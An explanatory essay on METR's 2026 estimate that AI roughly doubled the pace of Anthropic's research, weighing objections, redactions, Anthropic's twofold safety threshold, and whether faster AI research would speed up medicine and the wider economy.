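The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the scores changed direction. If so, better coding agents and faster progress coincided partly by chance, and evidence that AI caused the faster progress has to come from 2026.

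In interviews about that period, one Anthropic researcher credited AI with promising discoveries made because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant and makes few contributions on its own, but METR saw signs that this would soon change. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

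Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it admits that the public now has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR also writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together.

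McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risks that METR is worried about. That's a reasonable argument, but a company that follows it will publish less of its evidence for a fast take-off as that evidence gets stronger.

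### A jump or a steeper line?

Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for such a jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Suppose a score used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year. (These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.) If you draw a single line through the new results, the ratio is 1.9. But if 5 of the 19 points came from one unusually large training run, only 14 came from ordinary research, and the ratio is 1.4. Both ratios fit the past year, but the first implies another 19 points next year, while the second implies 14 unless the company makes another unusual jump in scale.

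METR's finding about compute doesn't fully answer this. A company's compute can grow at the same average rate as before while the amount used for its models increases in jumps, and one of those jumps may have come just after October 2025. The three unreleased models are more helpful because they show what happened after Mythos, but they cover only a few months.

The acceleration also drops to about 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, so that its acceleration exaggerates that of the field. A company that is behind can copy what has worked elsewhere, but only until it takes the lead. Or rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would have inflated their earlier scores and made Anthropic's acceleration look too small in comparison.

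Public data can partly settle this. Tadepalli, whose estimates of the returns to research were among the more cautious, tried to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris answers Ord differently. He says the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously, so it can reasonably believe in a larger acceleration than the public scores support. But readers who have only the public evidence can't tell whether METR is right, so they should take the 1.4 figure seriously.

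Greenblatt had criticised AI 2027's multipliers as too high and, according to Zvi, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. After reading the report, he says he was seriously wrong and thinks superintelligence within one or two years is much more likely than he did before. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

Greenblatt's reaction carries some weight because he had forecast a specific number, and METR's whole confidence interval lies above it. But if Ord's reading is correct, Greenblatt's original forecast was only slightly too low. Zvi wasn't surprised by the result. He notes that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its report on its Opus 5.5 model.

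### From eight times the code to twice the progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In informal polls on Slack, those who used Mythos Preview said it made them about four times as productive. By October, users of the best internal model put the figure at 12, double what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

| What the figure measures | Gain |
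|---|---|
| Productivity with Anthropic's best internal model, by users' own estimates | 12 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Productivity with Mythos Preview, by users' own estimates | 4 |
| Speed of work among AI users in METR's survey | 3 |
| Value of work among AI users in METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 |

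These figures can all be accurate at once, because the gains shrink between writing a line of code and producing a better model.

#### More code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of the eightfold figure, calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have no direct reason to pad their code.

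Kwa still thinks you can learn something from the figure. If researchers spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of coding and other work, then even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and produce only twice as much code. With the work per project fixed, an eightfold increase is possible only if coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of their time.

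Researchers are probably writing more code for each project than they used to. They might be using code to do things that once took thought or discussion, in which case the extra code is valuable. Kwa assumes something like this in estimating that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. But one objection in the LessWrong discussion of Kwa's note was that faster coding lets people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Much of the extra code would then go into ideas that fail.

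#### Faster work and more valuable work

AI users surveyed by METR reported a median gain of 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR had expected the answers about speed to be higher.

For example, a researcher might have an important analysis that would take 30 hours by hand, and a set of charts that would take 40 hours and that she would not normally make. With AI, the analysis takes 20 hours and the charts take 2. She has done 70 hours' worth of tasks in 22 hours, so she is working 3.2 times as fast. But if the charts are only as useful to her as 3 hours of analysis by hand, her 22 hours of work are worth 33 hours of her old work, a gain of only 1.5 times.

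People may also misjudge their own gains. METR's staff, who have spent years studying this subject, gave lower estimates than others did. METR found the survey answers mostly consistent with one another, and only 3% of respondents gave answers odd enough to remove, but this consistency doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its survey of Anthropic staff was little use as evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR considers the more recent Slack polls very weak evidence too, because staff put little effort into answering them.

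#### Faster people and a faster company

Even accurate answers wouldn't show how much faster the company makes progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what the factor of four would mean. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic wouldn't care whether it kept its AI systems or gave them up to have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without getting tired. That speed-up would have to apply to everything the employees do, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers it very unlikely that AI was already this useful, and would expect powerful AI much sooner if it were.

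An employee who says "four times" may be thinking only of the parts of the job where AI helps. Bottlenecks can also make a company's speed-up smaller than the one its employees report. Suppose programmers are the slowest stage in a project, and the people who review their work could handle at most twice as many projects as they do now. If AI makes the programmers 12 times as fast, each can truthfully report a 12-fold gain, but the company finishes only twice as many projects because the reviewers are now the slowest stage.

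Experiments are another such stage, since they need chips as well as people. You can get a rough idea of their effect by working backwards from METR's result. If half of AI progress normally comes from growing compute, and compute keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithmic progress must be 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast:

(2.8 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.9

If labour and compute matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, so a 2.8-fold speed-up requires about 8 times as much labour (2.8²). Counting only the 80% that METR attributes to AI lowers this to about 6 times.

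Under the square-root rule, an overall speed-up of about 2 requires large individual gains, larger than the factor of four that Redwood Research found hard to believe. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that such gains are imaginary. The gains may not need to be that large, however. Research may depend less on compute than the rule assumes, or the benchmarks may have risen faster than the ability they are meant to measure. Ord may also be right about the scores, in which case algorithmic progress is 1.8 times as fast and needs only about three times the labour.

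### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The difference between a speed-up of 1.4 and one of 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but Anthropic didn't believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The report also credited Claude with a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its products.

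The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also thought it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR's own calculation, from one of the indicators in the private report, gave 1.97.

A ratio of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public statement was literally true. But over a year, the difference amounts to 11 days of progress, and nobody can measure research that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

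In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But it disagreed about the warning threshold, which it thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. Cotra read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

Anthropic's public statement compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 compares it with the past pace. Either ratio can be the higher one. Removing the fifth of the acceleration that METR attributes to other causes lowers its ratio to about 1.7, but adding the help that AI was already giving before October 2025 raises it. If AI had been making progress 20% faster during that baseline period, the ratio to a world without AI would be about 2.1 (1.72 × 1.2). Whether a company has crossed its own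 threshold could therefore depend on how much AI was helping during the baseline period, which nobody measured at the time.

Anthropic has since changed its position. In the latest filing for its stock-market flotation, it says it has crossed the threshold, Rodriguez reports. The company based this on both the current pace of its research and what it expects from its next models, so the claim isn't a new measurement of the current ratio. Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications, but not what it will do. A few days earlier, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress, including where it stands against its safety policy and what new security measures it is taking.

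Other companies have published less that would allow a comparison. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, but that goal doesn't measure how much faster research is going.

### Research that a computer can't mark

The tests behind the 1.9 figure mostly have answers that are easy to check. Much of research depends on judgments that are harder to check, such as which question is worth asking and whether an odd result is a discovery or a mistake.

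Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this part of the job in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

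Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has trained better models since. The result is also compatible with METR's findings, because an agent that can do all the engineering greatly helps a researcher who knows what to ask for. It is stronger evidence against the idea that AI could soon replace the researcher. Naam's evidence that progress on research tasks inside OpenAI has been slower than on benchmarks also counts against that idea.

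The index could also be missing progress. METR notes that the index's growth has sometimes understated how much more AI systems could do in the real world. For example, scores on mathematics tests haven't accelerated much, according to Rodriguez, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test can't measure this progress if its hardest question is easier than the problems the systems are now solving.

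### Getting from 2 to 100

A century of progress in a year is a speed-up ratio of 100, which is 50 times the ratio of 2 that METR measured. The ratio would have to double about 5.6 times to go from 2 to 100.

AI 2027's multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress, but this hardly changes the answer. If compute grows as usual, an overall speed-up of 2 means that algorithmic progress is about 3 times as fast, and going from 3 to 100 takes just over five doublings.

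How long the ratio would take to get from 2 to 100 depends on how quickly it rises, if it rises at all. At one doubling every six months, it would take less than three years. At one doubling a year, it would take until the middle of 2032. In METR's survey, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. If a company's speed-up grew by 25% a year, the rate they predicted for the value of their work from 2026 to 2027, it would take about 17 years.

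Each doubling also gets harder in one respect. By Amdahl's law, a company can double its pace by having AI do half of the work instantly, but each further doubling requires AI to take over half of the work that remains. Kirgis and colleagues' rejected papers suggest that judgement calls may be among the last parts AI takes over.

The slowest part of research comes to dominate because it takes up more and more of the remaining time, whereas Todd's figures for AI companies' revenue show the fastest-growing part coming to dominate. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at three to four times a year and Anthropic at about ten times, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Once Anthropic makes up nearly all of the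 total, growth will stop speeding up unless Anthropic itself accelerates.

#### Is the ratio itself rising?

Anthropic's progress has probably accelerated, but that doesn't mean its speed-up ratio is still rising. METR's ratio of 1.9 compares a single slope before October 2025 with a single slope after it. The ratio would be 1.9 if progress jumped to 1.9 times the old pace that autumn and then held steady, but also if it sped up all year, from 1.4 times the old pace to 2.4 times. These two histories lead to very different forecasts.

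Anthropic estimated a ratio of at least 1.5, then 1.7, and METR followed with 1.9, all within a couple of months. METR got a higher number than 1.7 by adding newer models to the data. The increase could mean that the ratio is rising, or that the earlier estimates included too few models to show how steep the line already was.

Some signs suggest that the ratio is rising. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased again, and it can't rule out much faster progress within six months. Claude's share of research work has grown, and staff say that each new model helps them more than the last. According to Zvi, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. An earlier METR pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, had forecast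 only that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade.

But these facts are mostly about research inputs, and gains in inputs lead to smaller gains in the models themselves. The share of work that Claude leads also can't rise past 100%, and the resulting speed-up ratio depends on how much slow work is left at the end.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute and experiment compute, and found none that seemed likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the 11 weeks. A year without a serious bottleneck might allow one or two more doublings of the ratio, but hardly five.

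Rodriguez and Zvi both put the real world a few months ahead of *AI 2027*, the most famous forecast, because research in that story doesn't reach the speed that METR found until early 2027. In August, AI Futures Project thought that the research speed-up was further behind the story's schedule than anything else it tracked, but it didn't have METR's data. The change from "behind" to "ahead" within three months indicates how uncertain the present ratio is, let alone its trend.

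Anthropic's next few models should help distinguish between three explanations. If Ord is right about a one-off jump, growth in the scores should settle at about 1.4 times the old rate. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, the scores should keep rising at about 1.9 times the old rate. If the ratio is climbing, growth should accelerate again, and by late 2027 there should be enough models to see this.

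## Would faster AI research speed up the rest of science and technology as much?

The twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic applies only to making AI models. People who hear "a century of progress in a year" tend to think of cures, new materials and cheap energy, and AI companies often mention faster AI research and such benefits together. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, moves from AI that can build itself to "enormous good for the world in science, healthcare, and beyond" in one sentence. Faster AI research may well lead to those benefits, but medicine also needs patients and industry needs factories, so the claim of a century of progress in either needs a separate argument.

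AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that AI can speed up one step of research far more than the field as a whole. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. That is a speed-up ratio of 80 for one step in biology, but medicine didn't advance by 80 years. They point out that AlphaFold mostly predicts a protein's final shape, and drug developers need to know much more than that.

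### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse still think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in ten years, meaning everything you would expect by 2125 if progress continued at the pace of the last hundred years. To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times faster. In that version, the first Moon landing comes less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum over Cuba.

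Their ten years begin soon after AI systems collectively match the research effort of all human researchers. They estimate what happens next from the trends of early 2025. The compute used to train leading models was growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these trends raised effective training compute more than tenfold a year. If companies used that gain to run models of the same ability with less compute, they could run about ten times as many on the same chips. The chips available for running models were also growing 2.5-fold a year, so the AI workforce could grow 10 × 2.5 = 25-fold a year.

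The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster, because it rises 25-fold a year, which is an increase of 2,400%, and 2,400 ÷ 4 = 600. Measured by how often each doubles, AI research effort grows only about 82 times faster, but that is still a very large difference.

They don't expect these trends to last unchanged, so they give two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers:

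| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | None | 2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Compute for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over the decade | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

#### From effort to progress

They convert research effort into progress using the same growth formula that others have applied to AI software, but with numbers for the whole economy. *A* is now the economy's productivity. They set *k* at 0.75, so 100 times the research effort makes progress about 30 times faster. They set *b*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. Dividing *k* by *b* gives returns to research of only 0.31, well below most estimates for AI software. Better technology in general therefore wouldn't sustain an explosion by itself, and the forecast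 depends on the AI workforce continuing to grow.

A century of progress is also a much smaller gain in this model than in AI software. Productivity in the model normally grows by 1.25% a year, so a century multiplies it by about 3.5, compared with 10^48 for AI software.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress into a decade takes at least a 600-fold increase in research effort, or roughly one doubling a year. (Solving the formula exactly gives about 2,600-fold if effort grows smoothly, and one doubling a year would bring only about 80 years of progress.) Even their conservative scenario far exceeds a 600-fold increase. They find that a ten-million-fold increase would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

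So far, the formula treats research as pure thought. To account for laboratories and physical work, they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, because about 70% of American research spending goes on labour. They then raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold. Their weights imply about 75,000-fold if effort grows smoothly and physical inputs don't grow at all, but that is still far less than ten million-fold.

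The weaker point is the form of the equation, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and physical inputs, so enough thought can make up for any shortage of laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. AI researchers first do the work that can run in parallel, and then most of them wait for experiments. Ten million times the effort then makes progress 13 times as fast, and they admit that the case for a century in a decade is no longer clear. Under this assumption the case fails, because progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade. The average is about seven times, which gives about 70 years of progress before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

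MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to reach or beat the benchmark of ten, and they base their confidence on their judgement about how far AI can get round the need for physical work. Neither equation produces that number. In the version without physical limits, a sudden jump to 5,500 times the starting effort would bring a century of progress in a single year.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar ratio for biology without using a formula. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He predicts that they would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine happen in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

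Amodei argues that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. They are often tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR gene editing. He thinks better researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and because many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could edit genes.

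The CRISPR story is good evidence that biology has been short of ideas. But if big discoveries like CRISPR account for half of progress, and only they come ten times faster, biology as a whole advances 5.5 times faster. For biology to advance ten times faster, the rest has to speed up as well. Amodei believes it will, because he thinks the rest mostly follows from the big discoveries.

He lists five things that more intelligence can't easily overcome:

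- Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no one can predict them far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments change slowly.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip.

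For these reasons, Amodei is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in biology in one year. Too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new laboratory equipment. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up ratio between 100 and 200.

The two views are consistent if research has a fixed delay. Suppose any large advance in biology takes at least four years of experiments, however clever the researchers are, and everything else goes 1,000 times faster. A century of progress then takes 4.1 years, a speed-up ratio of 24. A thousand years of progress takes five years, a ratio of 200. The AI is equally capable in both cases, but the four-year delay lowers the ratio less over a longer period.

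### A drug that takes ten years

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, seven of them in clinical trials. (The real average for trials is nearly 7.5 years, according to OpenAI.) If AI makes the other three years of work 100 times faster, that work takes 11 days. The drug still takes just over seven years, so the speed-up ratio is 1.4. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the trials stay slow.

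The ratio rises quickly if the trials get shorter:

| Time in trials | Total time | Speed-up ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 7 years | 1.4 |
| 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.8 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 9.7 |
| 26 days | 37 days | 100 |

Amodei has suggested that clinical trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Part of his reasoning is that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so companies need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. Regulators can approve a treatment quickly when it works very well, as they did with the COVID vaccines, which took nine months.

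Ruxandra Teslo, co-founder of a project to make clinical trials cheaper and quicker, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Experiments on rats predict unusually well which drugs will work, and 83.7% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for drugs in general. But fractures are rare, so a trial must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

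Companies could shorten such trials by measuring something that changes sooner than the fracture rate, such as bone density. But getting regulators to accept bone density as a substitute took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability. The problem is worse for ageing, because a trial that waits to see whether people live longer takes decades. Amodei thinks the compressed century could double the human lifespan to 150, but he acknowledges that researchers would need a reliable early measure of ageing.

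Fewer failures would help even if each trial took as long as before. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail. If a disease took three attempts to cure, each lasting ten years and building on the last failure, people would need 30 years. An AI that succeeded on the first attempt would need seven, a ratio of 4.3. If trials also took only a year, the ratio would be 29. Teslo doubts that AI can predict success this well from animals and cells alone. It would need much more data from people, which also comes from trials.

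AI could also run many trials at once. If regulators normally approve 50 new drugs a year, they approve 5,000 in a century. If AI designed all 5,000 in a few days and they all worked, they could go through trials together and reach patients in about seven years. Medicine would then advance 14 times as fast as usual, measured by the number of new drugs, even though each drug would arrive only 1.4 times as fast. This is the strongest defence of Amodei's forecast. However, hospitals would have to start ten times as many trials a year as usual, or 100 times as many if 90% of the drugs still failed, and no drug could build on what doctors learned from the others.

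### How much growth comes from research?

A century's worth of discoveries might not raise incomes as much as a century of ordinary growth would. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American output per worker since 1988. Of the 1.9% annual growth, private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points, and they put public research at about the same. Roughly half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of know-how.

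If research went ten times faster and nothing else changed, its contribution to annual growth in output per worker would rise from 0.4 percentage points to 4, and total growth would rise from 1.9% to 5.5%. A decade would then bring a century of research but only about 29 years of growth at the old rate.

This is probably too pessimistic, because research and equipment aren't really separate. Companies buy new machines partly because researchers have invented better ones, and giving every worker more 1988 computers would have achieved much less.

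Erdil and Barnett also think AI could make the economy grow ten times as fast or more, but mainly by doing ordinary jobs. They expect AI to automate many of those jobs before it automates research jobs. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that an AI could do only six of them by abstract reasoning alone, including only one of the five most important. An AI that could do the whole job, including preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, could probably do most other jobs too.

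The AI Amodei describes doesn't need to handle the samples itself. It could direct people in the laboratory, as a professor directs graduate students. This would let AI start running biology research sooner, but the number of people in the laboratory would then limit how much research it could do.

A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives reasons to expect companies to automate AI research early. AI researchers are expensive, regulators mostly leave them alone, and a bad idea does little harm if other ideas succeed, whereas surgery needs to go right every time. If this is correct, AI research could have a very high speed-up ratio for years while other fields barely speed up.

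### From invention to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the longest delays come after an invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the world. Prospect reports that they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. Hospitals, for example, have tried using AI to predict conditions such as sepsis, but the systems have often failed in real use.

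They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the time everyone else takes to adopt those products. Narayanan, in slides published by the World Bank, gives the example of electric power, which required factories to reorganise. He also cites estimates from the early years of generative AI that 40% of American adults used it, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

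Slow adoption can slow invention too, because developers learn from seeing their products in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's cars, which have needed about 20 years of development and road tests. AlphaZero could test its moves entirely on a computer. AI research comes closer to this than medicine, which, like driving, depends more on tests in the real world.

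Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would still hold if AI began improving itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that benefits and risks come from using AI, and that many limits on its power lie outside the AI system. In 2026, they applied the same framework to particular jobs. In February, they and Justin Curl argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper, and in June, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that coding agents won't replace software engineers.

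*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start doesn't prove AI will keep behaving like past technologies. That's a fair criticism of the comparison with electricity, because a sufficiently capable AI might redesign a factory, which electric motors couldn't do. But it still couldn't make a hospital adopt a new design, so the objection is stronger against delays in engineering than against delays in deciding whether to adopt the results.

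### Simulations, robots and new factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think physical bottlenecks won't prevent a century of progress in a decade. The first is that overall progress is an average across fields, so there could be a century's worth even if medicine stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced enough. This makes the forecast easier to meet, but less relevant to people who mainly care about medicine.

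They also expect simulations to replace some experiments in fields such as biochemistry and materials science. The remaining experiments would be far better designed, since AI researchers could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing and analysing them. People could run more of them in parallel at first, and robots could take over later. These replies are good where scientists already understand a system well enough to simulate it, but less convincing for human disease, where Teslo's point about missing data applies.

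If robots could also mine materials, build factories and make more robots, industry could grow without more human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion, and think output could eventually double every few years or even every few months. They expect robots to get much cheaper as production grows. Solar panels have become about 20% cheaper each time total production doubled, and at that rate a humanoid robot would cost 97.5% less by the time factories were making a billion a year.

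A century of growth at 3% a year is 4.3 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would need a little over four years to grow that much. To do it in one year, it would have to double every 12 weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect industry to start out growing nearly that fast, because people will have to build the first robots.

### Evidence from 2026

AI systems have begun to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, and checking a proof doesn't require patients or factories, so mathematics could be one of the first fields outside AI to reach a very high speed-up ratio. But technology may not speed up with it. RSA encryption, which has protected much of the internet's traffic, relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. RSA's inventors published it in 1977, after computers had made it useful, and an earlier proof of Euler's theorem wouldn't have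 made RSA available sooner.

Biology offers a more direct test, because 2026 is the first year that a sizeable group of AI-designed drugs has reached Phase 3, the large trials that determine whether a drug works. Santoro (2026) argues that AI has transformed the search for new molecules but added little to the expensive stages where most drugs fail. Mahajan, in *AI After Drug Development*, agrees that finding candidate drugs isn't the bottleneck, although he works for a company that uses AI to develop cancer treatments.

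According to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a set of unsigned notes from a 2026 conference, it takes about ten years to get from starting a drug project to approval, as it has for decades. The notes say companies already use AI routinely to prepare regulatory documents, choose trial sites and enrol patients, so AI is also helping with the slow part of the process, but not yet enough to shorten the total time.

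This is evidence against the idea that speeding up drug discovery quickly speeds up medicine. It is much weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which assumes an AI far more capable than the ones that designed these drugs several years ago. At the usual pace, a drug that AI designs today would finish its trials in about 2033.
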